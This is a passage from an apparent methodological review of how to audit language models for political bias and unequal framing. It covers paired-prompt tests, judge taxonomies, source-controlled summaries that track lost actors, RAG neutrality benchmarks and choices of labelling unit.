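All seven open-weight models in the study treated the main pairs less evenly than the controls. Average inconsistency scores on the main pairs ranged from 2.87 for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Qwen3.5-122B. The gap between main and control pairs is the better measure of political bias, and it ranged from 0.50 for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-OSS-20B had the third-highest score on the main pairs, 4.53, but it also scored 3.75 on the controls, so most of its inconsistency was unrelated to real conflicts.

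As a further check, the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the prompt's opening sentence. Swapping the countries produced scores 1.24 points higher than rewording did on the main pairs and 0.57 points higher on the controls.

Raw scores for each dimension can be misleading. Argumentation scored highest on the main pairs, at 1.18 out of 3, but it also scored 1.00 on the controls and 0.94 after rewording alone. Framing rose most from the controls to the main pairs, by 0.31 on average, and attribution rose by 0.25. Attribution is the dimension closest to agent deletion, and Abboud and colleagues base it partly on the study of passives in crime reports by Henley and colleagues. Its rise is modest on a three-point scale, and it covers every way of assigning responsibility, so it doesn't show how often actors were left out.

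Paired-prompt tests need a rule for scoring refusals. Abboud and colleagues count it as unequal treatment when a model refuses to answer, or rejects the scenario's premise (for example, by calling the events factually wrong), for only one of the two countries. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% of the main pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. Leaving out pairs with refusals lowered Qwen3.5-122B's score from 4.96 to 3.56, and leaving out pairs with rejected premises lowered it to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B's low score reflects its frequent refusals of both versions, which count as equal treatment, rather than fairness. An audit should therefore report refusals separately from differences in wording.

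An average over all countries can also hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine had the highest scores across models, at 5.33 and 5.24, and Ethiopia–Eritrea had the lowest, at 2.89. For the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scenarios involving China scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than the other main pairs. No other model showed a difference above 0.55.

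### What the judge compares

The judge's instructions determine which differences count. The most detailed instructions come from the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test called Polarized Contrastive Pairs from 50 left-coded topics and 50 right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used five templates, such as "Argue that" and "Tell me how", to prompt the model to present each topic as good, bad, right or wrong, which gives 1,000 pairs of queries. GPT-5.5 then rates the two answers together as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.

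The judge works from a taxonomy of 38 techniques in seven categories.

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Presenting a group's most extreme member as typical |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | "Death tax" for "inheritance tax" |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | "The regime" for "the government" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | "Mistakes were made" for "The CEO made mistakes" |
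| Sourcing and authority | 5 | "The respected analyst" against "the partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to the critic's similar fault |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Scrutinizing only one side's claims |

Two of the seven techniques under agency and causality, the passive voice and nominalization, remove an actor. A third concerns how a text explains success and failure, for example by blaming an opponent's failure on character and an ally's on circumstances. The other four create or weaken links between statements. A writer can undercut a point with "but" or "however", place two facts side by side to suggest a connection, mention somebody alongside something disreputable, or imply that one event caused another because it came first.

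The list leaves out two of the ways an English sentence can omit the actor: intransitive verbs ("three people died") and abstract subjects ("tensions escalated"). Phan and colleagues intend the taxonomy as a guide, not a checklist, so a judge may notice these anyway, but an auditor who reuses the list should add them.

GPT-5.5's answers to the same critical question about Christianity and Islam show what the judge can find. The model wrote a long catalogue of harms for Christianity, but for Islam it declined "a blanket attack" and offered a shorter list with more qualifications. On the treatment of women, the answer about Christianity makes the religion the grammatical agent ("Christianity has often reinforced male authority"). In the answer about Islam, patriarchal interpretations of religious texts "have been used to restrict women's rights", with no mention of who used them. Elsewhere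 both answers name agents, but these are Christian "authorities" who persecuted people in one and "extremist Islamist movements" that caused harm in the other. A count of missing actors would not detect this difference in the kind of agent named.

The judge combines all 38 techniques into one grade per pair, so the published results do not show how often agency was the problem. The pairs also vary in how well they match. Obama and Reagan held the same office, but the set also pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. Fair answers about how good systemic racism and individualism are should differ, so some of the inconsistency in the scores may come from mismatched pairs.

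Most of the prompts also ask for a verdict on a person or idea rather than an account of an event. Phan and colleagues cite work on events by Huff and Lucas, who found that models were more likely to classify hypothetical incidents as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when Christian or left-wing.

#### Consistency and helpfulness

Phan and colleagues call the average grade Sentiment Consistency, but it is closer to rhetorical consistency because it covers far more than positive and negative tone. They also report Helpfulness Consistency, for which the judge rates each answer on its own as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Despite its name, this score is the average helpfulness of the answers. If the three ratings are equally spaced, a model that fully helps one side and doesn't help the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both.

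The two scores are best read together because a model can look consistent by hedging every answer. When the researchers added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to prompts for Claude Opus 4.7, rhetorical consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a model adopts whatever slant the prompt invites. They expect such a model to score low on rhetorical consistency, but this is less certain because two equally one-sided answers would be consistent with each other.

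Phan and colleagues also ran several models on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, and the results look much better there.

| Model | Rhetorical consistency | Helpfulness | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
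| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

The last row comes from a training method that used about 1,000 prompts and rewarded answers for being helpful and for falling midway between a left-slanted and a right-slanted sample answer. Training and evaluation used different judge models but the same taxonomy, so the gain from 20.9% to 61.5% mainly shows that a model can learn to avoid what the taxonomy lists.

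Newer models are not reliably more consistent. GPT-5 scored 42.6% on consistency, higher than its successor GPT-5.5. The much older Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6%, though its helpfulness score was only 24.4%.

The wording of the request can matter as much as the model. In the main comparison of nine models, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second, behind the trained Qwen3-14B, with an average of 47.4%. It scored 71.0% on "Argue that" prompts but 18.0% on plain "Tell me how" prompts. It would have ranked first in an audit that used only "Argue that" prompts and sixth in one that used only "Tell me how" prompts.

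#### How 38.0% and 90% can both be right

GPT-5.5's two results measure different things. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed when the grader finds the two responses similarly helpful. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other would do badly. The sentences about Christianity and Islam quoted above could appear in two equally long and well-supported answers, and that pair would pass.

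The percentages are also calculated differently. Anthropic's 90% is the share of pairs that pass, whereas 38.0% is an average of grades on a three-level scale. If those grades count as 100, 50 and 0, a model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50%, yet it could pass every pair on a test of helpfulness. The prompts differ as well, so the 52-point gap does not measure the effect of the judge's instructions alone. But the gap does mean that a 90% score for even-handedness is not evidence of even framing.

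Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off when it published the test in November 2025. It wrote that any model is less likely to pass a test with more dimensions, but that a test of length alone would miss "subtle bias in word choice", so it compromised between the two. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Each pair makes requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

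Two further measures record how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. For framing, the overall rate of acknowledgment matters less than whether the model adds caveats equally to both sides. Graders can also interpret "similarly helpful" differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes an evaluation of political even-handedness.

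OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The versions change the user's slant and often the question itself. On immigration, one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, and another asks about the biggest costs of an open border. The test does not compare answers, and if it did, a difference between them could have several causes.

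A version of GPT-5 grades each answer separately, from 0 for no bias to 1 for strong bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts shifted the answers most.

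OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that figure covers all its traffic, most of which is not about politics. One-sided coverage is the fault closest to unequal framing. The grader can detect it within a single answer, but it cannot detect that a model names the police in one conversation less often than it names protesters in another.

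### Separating the name from the circumstances

Even a well-matched pair does not show why the answers differ. The name may trigger a stock explanation, or it may lead the model to assume circumstances that the prompt does not mention. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish these causes, Symmetry Decomposition Evaluation, which presents each pair to the model in three forms.

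The surface form swaps only the label, for example by changing "A Black employee is repeatedly interrupted in meetings" to "A White employee is repeatedly interrupted in meetings".

The structural form replaces race with two positions at work. A person in one position starts with less authority, has to fight for the right to speak, and can lose credibility through interruptions. Colleagues treat a person in the other position as an ordinary authority.

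The conditional form restores the labels and also states the circumstances. The prompts describe a Black employee and a White employee who both have the weaker position, then a Black employee and a White employee who both have ordinary authority.

If the model's explanations now depend on the stated circumstances and not on the label, the initial difference probably came from an assumption about those circumstances. If the explanations still differ between two employees in identical positions, the label itself is changing them, which is much stronger evidence of bias. The comparison does not show whether equal treatment is the right standard.

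Han built 32 families of such prompts about workplaces, hiring, security screening and similar settings. Each family has nine prompts: two surface, two structural, four conditional and one about the general principle. Han counted a surface difference as overstated if it scored at least 2 and shrank in the structural form. This happened in 12 of the 32 families for GPT-5.1 and in 11 for GPT-5-mini. On this evidence, an audit that only swaps names will often overstate the difference.

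The remaining 20 families are not all confirmed biases, because Han's "stable" group includes families with little difference in any form. Only a family with a clear surface difference could count as overstated. The overstated share should therefore be higher than 12 in 32 among the differences that a simple swap would have flagged.

The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the count of 12 families. If 12 of the 32 families scored at least 2, the average across all 32 would be at least 0.75 unless some scores are negative, but the average surface score reported for GPT-5.1 is 0.656. The classification may rest on a different set of scores, and Han found that the scores shift with the model judge's instructions. The count is more useful as a warning that surface tests can mislead than as an estimate of how often they do.

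Decomposition can also reveal a difference. Asked why a Black or a White person in a workplace conflict might seem to lack emotional control, the model gave balanced answers in the surface form. In the structural form, it cited lasting damage to reputation and colleagues who read assertiveness as a threat for one position, and gave a weaker version of the same explanation for the other. Some difference is expected because the structural prompts describe unequal positions. Han's structural conditions come from AI-assisted drafts with citations to research, and he does not claim that every condition is an established fact about the group it stands for. An auditor should check them before treating the structural answers as a baseline.

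The model's answers to the same question were worded clearly differently for women and men. Observers might misjudge a woman, it said, because of stereotypes that label women "too emotional", while a man might seem to lack control "because he openly shows strong emotions". Neither answer is hostile, and each is plausible alone. But the first attributes the impression to the observers and the second to the man's conduct, although the prompts gave no information about how either person had behaved.

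The same three forms could work for prompts about police and protesters. The surface prompts would swap who fired. The structural prompts would replace the names with descriptions of each group's powers, such as an armed group with legal authority to use force and a group without it. The conditional prompts would restore the names and state, for both groups, either that the people who fired were under attack or that they were not. If the model still left out who fired more often for police than for protesters when neither group was under attack, an assumption that the police were under threat could not explain the difference.

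A score that measures the difference between two answers will miss a slant they share. In one of Han's more controversial cases, one prompt defended a diversity hiring policy and the other presented it as reverse discrimination. The model was given evidence supporting the policy's rationale, and it favored corrective hiring in both answers. An auditor needs a fixed reference outside the pair to detect that kind of slant.

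## Testing against a source text

A source text can serve as that fixed reference. In a source-controlled test, the auditor gives the model a document to summarize, retell or answer questions from, and compares the output with the document. This separates framing that came from the document from framing the model introduced. For example, a summary that reads "three protesters were shot dead" repeats the journalist's omission if the article used the same phrase, but if the article stated that police shot them, the model left out the police.

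When a chatbot answers an ordinary question, nobody can tell which training texts its wording came from, so an audit can't separate the framing the model inherited from the framing it added. Testing against a source text makes this possible, but the source then becomes the standard for judging the output. A model that faithfully reproduces a slanted article has added no framing, but its readers still get the slant, so an audit should report inherited and added framing separately.

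### Recording the source and marking the changes

The auditor first lists the actors in the source, what they did, the causes it states, and who makes each claim. The model then writes its version. The auditor marks each item as kept, lost or changed, and lists anything that appears only in the output.

Suppose an article about the fictional shooting reads: "Police opened fire on demonstrators outside the ministry on Friday, killing three. A police spokesman said protesters had thrown stones first." A model summarizes it as "Three people died outside the ministry on Friday after protesters threw stones and tensions escalated."

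| In the source | In the summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: police | Absent | Lost |
| Act: opened fire | Absent | Lost |
| Patients: demonstrators, three killed | "Three people died" | Deaths kept, victims' role lost |
| Cause: the gunfire killed them | "after protesters threw stones" | Lost, with another cause suggested |
| Attribution: a police spokesman alleged stone-throwing | "protesters threw stones" | Claim kept, attribution lost |
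| Nothing | "tensions escalated" | Added |

The police have disappeared from the summary, but their version of events is now a fact.

Every summary leaves things out, so the number of lost items means little by itself. A more useful figure covers only the acts that the summary still reports:

$$\text{agent loss} = \frac{\text{reported acts whose actor the source names and the output omits}}{\text{reported acts whose actor the source names}}$$

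The example reports two harmful acts, the killing and the stone-throwing, but omits who did the killing, so its agent loss is 50%. The loss is 100% for acts by the police and 0% for acts by the protesters. Acts that the summary leaves out need a separate count, because a summary could also favor the police by not mentioning the people they killed.

### When the source is already slanted

Models seem to keep most of the slant in a text, even when asked to remove it. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested this on articles with known slant. A model rewrote each of 60 short English news articles in nine ways, keeping the facts but changing the evaluative words, the order of information, or the prominence of the actors (through grammatical subject, voice and attribution). Liu logged every edit in the resulting 540 variants. Three other models then had to identify the slant in each variant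 and write a minimally framed version, without seeing the original.

The rewritten articles scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts, but they reversed only 4.4% to 6.8% of the edits. Even when a model had correctly identified both the type and the direction of the slant, only 7.1% of the edits (75 of 1,052) were reversed. The scoring may miss some reversals that use new wording, but that probably does not explain such a large gap between the two measures.

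The models had trouble recognizing changes to the actors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly identified none of them. Kimi-K2.6 did best, but it also reported slant in 75% of the unaltered articles. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's own account of whether an article is slanted, and a publisher can't assume that asking for a neutral rewrite will restore a missing actor.

A model that draws on several slanted sources also has to choose between them. Many assistants now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds documents and writes an answer from them. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such answers built from 1,907 questions about American politics. Each question comes with three articles on the same issue, one each from a left-leaning, a center and a right-leaning outlet, for 5,721 articles in total.

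To find out what each article contributes, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer the question from that article alone, and split the answers into about 71,400 atomic facts. About 47,000 appeared in more than one article's answer, and 19,200 appeared in only one but were neutral. The researchers call the other 5,200 informationally biased because each appeared in only one article's answer and its inclusion might sway readers, although it could well be true. An automated pipeline applied these labels and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

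The model under test then answers the question from all three articles. Let *A* be the facts in its answer, *U* the shared and neutral facts, *B*ₖ the biased facts from the article with leaning *k*, and *B* the biased facts from all three. The scores are

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|U \cap A|}{|U|} \qquad \text{BiasRatio} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{SBias}_k = \frac{|B_k \cap A|}{|B_k|}$$

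Coverage measures how much of the source's ordinary information the answer keeps. BiasRatio is the density of biased facts in the answer, and SBias is the share of one side's biased facts that the answer repeats.

Models' answers included biased facts at least as often as shared and neutral ones. Answers from LLaMA-2-7B contained about 48% of the shared and neutral facts, but 55% of the biased facts from left-leaning articles, 57% from center articles and 60% from right-leaning articles. The evidence that models favor one side is weak. The four models in this comparison repeated biased facts from right-leaning articles 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than those from center articles, but every confidence interval included zero. On a subset of 500 questions, the direction of the difference varied between models.

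Larger models repeated more of the biased facts. The share was 6 to 13 points higher, depending on the leaning, in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3.1 showed a smaller increase with size.

Attempts to reduce the bias mostly made the answers less informative. When the prompt explained the three leanings and asked for balance, the share of each side's biased facts that Qwen2-7B repeated fell by 2 to 5 points, but its coverage also fell, from 54.0% to 44.8%. Training LLaMA-2-7B on pairs of more and less biased answers cut its BiasRatio from 7.9% to 2.6%, but it also halved its coverage and raised its SBias scores to between 57% and 63%. These results are hard to reconcile because, by the formulas, a shorter answer that repeats more of the biased facts should have a higher BiasRatio. The averages may cover different sets of answers,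 so the low BiasRatio is not good evidence that the training worked.

These scores also fail to detect when an answer leaves out who did something. Suppose only one of the three articles reports that police fired first, and the pipeline labels that fact as likely to sway readers. An answer that omits the fact is then scored as less biased.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found a related side effect when 13 models summarized groups of left, center and right articles. In all three model families, prompts that asked for fairness lowered one of the paper's five measures, entity coverage, which is the share of the people, organizations and places named in the articles that also appear in the summary. Entity coverage is only a rough check for missing actors, because it counts names and so misses actors described by common nouns such as "police" and "protesters".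 The attitude that summaries showed toward the most frequently mentioned entities barely changed with any of the prompts.

### When the model has more freedom

Models add more framing of their own when they retell an article as a story than when they summarize it. For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) collected 2,000 English news articles from 2014 to 2026, covering events in seven regions, from trade talks to massacres. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each summarized every article at a compression ratio of 0.55. For each article, one of the three also wrote a story of about 200 words in the voice of an assigned narrator. The twelve narrators included a victim, a perpetrator, a rescuer, a journalist and a neutral observer.

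The models wrote 1,926 stories and refused the other 74 requests, 72 of which had gone to Claude. The main comparison uses the 1,923 articles for which the same model wrote both a summary and a story. The researchers released the results as a dataset called ReTold-2k.

The two models that had not written a text compared it with the article and looked for six types of distortion. The percentages below are averages over the three judges.

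| Distortion | What should have survived | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act keeps its agent | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal Fading | A stated cause stays linked to its effect | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Role Reversal | Perpetrator and victim keep their places | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claim Laundering | A contested claim keeps its attribution | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective Omission | The account keeps who did what to whom | 43.7% | 32.9% |
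| Invented Addition | Facts about the event come from the source | 41.7% | 54.6% |

A story told by a victim can reasonably leave out what the victim could not have known. So for each distortion, the judge also decided whether it followed naturally from the narrator's viewpoint or would misinform any reader about what happened and who was responsible. Under the instructions, no viewpoint justified changing who did what to whom, or what caused what.

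The table counts only unwarranted distortions. Excluding the warranted ones removed a third of the detections in stories, including more than half of the selective omissions but under 4% of the Causal Fading cases. Summaries have no narrator, so all their distortions counted as unwarranted, which if anything understates the difference between stories and summaries.

Park and colleagues group the first three rows as accountability distortions. Vanishing Actor was about six times as common in stories as in summaries, and Causal Fading seven times. The judges differed widely in strictness, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but each judge found these distortions at least 3.4 times as often in stories. The increase also appeared in news about neutral events, where at least one judge found an accountability distortion in 23.5% of the stories, compared with 6.0% of the summaries. For the most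 severe events, the figures were 40.0% and 9.5%.

The researchers attribute the rise to the freedom of storytelling, but the stories were also shorter. The stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, so the stories had less room to explain who did what and why. The story prompt also asked for a vivid style. Testing 200-word summaries would have shown how much of the rise was due to length alone.

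#### Fewer passives, fewer actors

Counting passives would have misled the auditor, because the stories lost the most actors but had the lowest share of passives. Passives made up 13.5% of predicates in the articles, 11.4% in the summaries and 6.5% in the stories. Agentless passives also fell, from 11.6% in the articles to 5.9% in the stories.

A retelling of an article about an arrest in Cagliari, Italy, shows how this can happen. According to the article, a man persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home "and then allegedly raped her". GPT-5.4 mini, retelling it as a neutral observer, wrote that the man invited the woman to his home, that they talked, and that "as the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault."

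Compared with the source, the sentence still says who made the invitation. It also still presents the rape as an allegation, with "alleged" in place of "allegedly". But it replaces the verb "raped", which had the man as its subject and the woman as its object, with the noun "assault", which has neither. The subject of "escalated" is "it", meaning the conversation. A grammar checker would flag nothing, because the sentence contains no passive and every clause has a subject. Both judges marked the sentence as an unwarranted Vanishing Actor.

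The change may still affect how readers judge the man, even though most will infer that he did it because he is the only suspect in the story. In the experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues, readers of "killed in an officer-involved shooting" understood who had killed the victim but still held the officer less responsible. The story also suggests a different kind of event, a conversation between two people that gets out of hand, whereas in the article the man lures his ex-partner and attacks her.

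#### Stories that pass a fact-check

Park and colleagues also checked the stories for claims that contradicted the source. Of the 1,445 stories about non-neutral events, 562 contained no contradiction. Judges detected an accountability distortion in 34.0% of those 562, but two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 stories (4.8%). The estimated share of contradiction-free stories that distort accountability therefore depends heavily on which judges are counted. The judges disagreed most over the perpetrator's responsibility.

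A test for contradictions is also less strict than the precision scores described earlier, because an invented detail can lack support without contradicting the source. Some of the 562 stories might have failed a stricter check for reasons unrelated to the missing actor.

Of the distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4% lightened the perpetrator's responsibility. The share is still 66% without the stories told by the perpetrator, so those stories do not explain the result. The neutral observer was the most lenient narrator, with 35 distortions that lightened responsibility and 2 that increased it. Only the bereaved family member clearly leaned the other way, with 44 that increased responsibility and 30 that lightened it. The investigator's split of 11 to 10 was too close to show a clear leaning.

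An even split is the wrong baseline for the 67.4%, however. Removing the agent of a harmful act usually makes that agent seem less responsible, so a count that includes Vanishing Actor will lean toward reduced responsibility even if the model favors neither party. The differences between narrators are more informative because the same definitions applied to all of them. They suggest that prompting for a detached, neutral voice can make the problem worse.

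### Why studies of summaries disagree

According to the ReTold-2k figures, summaries almost always keep the actor. Other studies have found framing changes in a fifth of summaries, or framing in around half. The results differ mainly because the studies define framing differently.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, counted a change of framing whenever a summary's overall sentiment differed from its source's. GPT-4o-mini classified both texts as positive, neutral or negative, and the score is the share of pairs with different labels:

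$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{source}}^{(i)} \neq f_{\text{summary}}^{(i)}\right]$$

Four small or older models summarized 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The label (positive, neutral or negative) changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases on average, and in 21.9% to 26.2% of the news summaries, depending on the model. Almost none of the news summaries changed from positive to negative or the reverse. Most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 8.6% of the interviews changed from neutral to negative and 11.2% from negative to neutral.

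An imperfect classifier would sometimes switch between neighboring labels even if the summaries were faithful. In one published example, a tablet review is classified as neutral and its summary as negative. The reviewer likes the apps and the price but complains about the storage and is returning the tablet. The summary includes the apps, the storage and the return. A reader might call either text mixed. An auditor could classify several faithful paraphrases of each source to measure how often the label changes anyway, then subtract that rate from the rate for the summaries.

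Despite its title, the study involved no readers, so it measures changes in text and not bias in users. The best remedy for sentiment changes in the Amazon reviews was to make negative words less likely during generation, which reduced the rate for Llama-3-8B from 14.5% to 13.6%. This would be risky for news because it could suppress words such as "shot" and "killed" where they are accurate.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) used a much broader definition. It counted a summary as framed if the summary presented the article through an identifiable interpretive lens, whether by emphasis, omission, evaluative wording or the assignment of responsibility. The paper applied this definition to 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from early models such as GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. A jury of three OpenAI models labeled each summary by majority vote.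 On the 320 summaries that experts also labeled, the jury agreed with them fairly well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.616).

The expert labels also served to correct the jury's count. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed. Each summary therefore counts as 0.778 or 0.163 instead of 1 or 0. If the jury labels a share *p* of a system's summaries as framed, the calibrated framing rate is

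$$FR = 0.778\,p + 0.163\,(1-p) = 0.163 + 0.615\,p$$

After calibration, the rate can only lie between 16.3% and 77.8%, and a 10-point difference in the jury's labels shrinks to about 6 points. The correction also assumes that the jury makes the same kinds of mistakes with every system.

Human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science news. Larger models often had higher rates than humans on both, and nearly all of them did on political news. Smaller models often had lower rates than humans, possibly because their summaries were too poor to express any frame. Models fine-tuned on this collection of BBC summaries had lower rates than their base versions, so training on restrained examples may help.

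These comparisons do not show whether a model added framing or inherited it from the article, because the benchmark is a human summary of the article, not the article itself. A model could score above the human rate by repeating framing that the BBC's journalist used later in the article. Length may also contribute to higher rates, although its correlation with framing was weak, at 0.19. The human summaries are single sentences, but the texts labeled framed averaged 147 words and the others 83, so many systems wrote far more than the journalists did.

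One of their examples also shows that a text labeled "not framed" can still omit the actor. The human summary, citing a study, reports that meat from donkeys, goats and water buffalo had "been sold as burgers and sausages" in South Africa. One system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". It is reasonable to label the system's version framed, since it adds an evaluation and drops the study. But the human version, labeled not framed, uses a passive that leaves out who sold the meat.

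Journalists who checked answers by hand found fewer problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at public broadcasters compared answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with the cited sources. They looked for editorialization, meaning words that imply a viewpoint or value judgment absent from the source. They found significant problems with it in 141 of 2,221 answers (6%), and in 11% of Gemini's answers. In one answer, ChatGPT cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for the view that Donald Trump's methods of setting tariffs were "simplistic, even flawed", though RTBF had used neither word.

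The journalists also found that 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. Copilot, for instance, presented the White House's explanation of how it calculated the tariffs as if nobody disputed it. This problem is close to Claim Laundering, which the ReTold-2k judges found in 44.9% of summaries. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap, since EBU and BBC counted only significant problems, while the ReTold-2k judges could mark any claim that had lost its attribution.

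The table compares how these definitions would treat a summary that changes "police shot three protesters dead" to "three protesters were shot dead".

| Study | What counts | Rate | Would the lost actor count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A harmful act loses its agent | 1.4% of summaries | Yes |
| Alessa and colleagues | Overall sentiment changes category | 21.9% to 26.2% of news summaries | Probably not, since both versions are negative |
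| Pastorino and Moosavi | The summary has an interpretive lens | 31% to 53% of human summaries, depending on topic; larger models often higher | Uncertain |
| EBU and BBC | The answer adds a viewpoint | 6% of answers | No, since it adds nothing |

Only the lowest rate in the table, 1.4%, measures agent deletion directly, and it comes from summaries that averaged about 300 words. A headline or one-sentence summary has far less room to name everyone, so that rate may not hold for them. An auditor of short summaries would have to measure agent deletion at that length.

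### Swapping the actor in the source

A source-controlled test shows what the model changed, but not whether it treats different actors alike. A model that drops the agent from a tenth of all violent acts may do so at the same rate for every actor. To detect unequal treatment, the auditor can add a paired test, giving the model two versions of the source article that differ only in who fired and comparing how often it drops the agent in each.

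Summaries can also differ in how directly they describe people from different groups. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) compared model summaries of case notes about men and women. Google's Gemma model tended to describe men directly ("he is disabled") and women euphemistically ("she requires assistance"), and it gave more emphasis to men's physical and mental health. Meta's Llama 3 showed no measurable difference. A care worker who relies on Gemma's summaries could underestimate how much help the women need. Someone looking only at sentiment scores would conclude that men were treated worse, because Gemma's summaries were more negative about them.

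## Labelling clauses and semantic roles

An auditor needs a list of the acts in each output to compare how often a model omits the police with how often it omits protesters. Two acts in a one-sentence summary are easy to pick out by eye, but two people doing this for hundreds of longer outputs would produce different lists. The audit therefore needs a fixed unit of text and a fixed set of labels.

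### Choosing the unit

The coarsest unit is the whole response, which Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They had eleven open models each write 1,000 news headlines on each of ten policy topics, such as gun control, and four events, such as the Hong Kong protests. They split framing into content (what a text covers) and style (how the text presents it). For content, they recorded which of 15 general themes, such as economics and morality, the headlines used and which people, places and organizations the headlines mentioned. For style, a classifier rated the sentiment toward each frequently mentioned entity.

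The split revealed differences between models that took the same side. Two sizes of LLaMA-2 both favored same-sex marriage, but the larger one mentioned legalization in 32% of its text on the subject and the smaller one in 15%. Neither half of the split covers who did what. "Police attack protesters" and "Protesters attack police" have the same theme and entities. The sentiment classifier might separate them, but its output would show only that one side looks worse. Bang and colleagues thought a neutral reference was too difficult to define, so they compared the models with one another. Their scores can therefore show that a model is unusual, but not that it departs from the facts.

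Some evidence suggests that the links between entities carry information that a list of entities does not. *RELATIO* (Ash, Gauthier and Widmer, 2022) extracted statements of who does what to whom from speeches in the US Congress between 1994 and 2015. A classifier using these statements identified a speaker's party 81% of the time, compared with 74% for one using only the entities. The test set had only 244 speakers and the confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

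*Exploring COVID-19 Framing Across Diverse Platforms* (Shi, Aghajari et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 518 news articles, 549 Reddit discussions and 570 state health bulletins. The three sources often shared vocabulary but differed substantially in the grammar around it. "Coronavirus" can be a label, as in "coronavirus pandemic", or the thing that acts, as in "the coronavirus infects people". However, the study recorded grammatical relations such as subject and object, not semantic roles.

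| Unit | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Themes, tone, refusals, one-sided coverage | Who did each act | One label per answer |
| Sentence | Whether an agentless structure occurs | Which of several acts lost its agent | Cheap, since software splits sentences well |
| Atomic claim | Whether the source supports each statement | The original grammar, which the splitter may rewrite | A model or a person must split and check every claim |
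| Clause | Which act lost its agent, and by what route | Acts inside nouns, and agents named in other clauses | Several labels per sentence |
| Predicate with its roles | Who did what to whom, whatever the word order | Emphasis, and agents named in other clauses | A trained parser, or coders who know the roles |

A sentence is too large a unit to label because it usually reports several events. The 11,289 sentences in one standard test set contain 32,617 verbs to label, nearly three per sentence.

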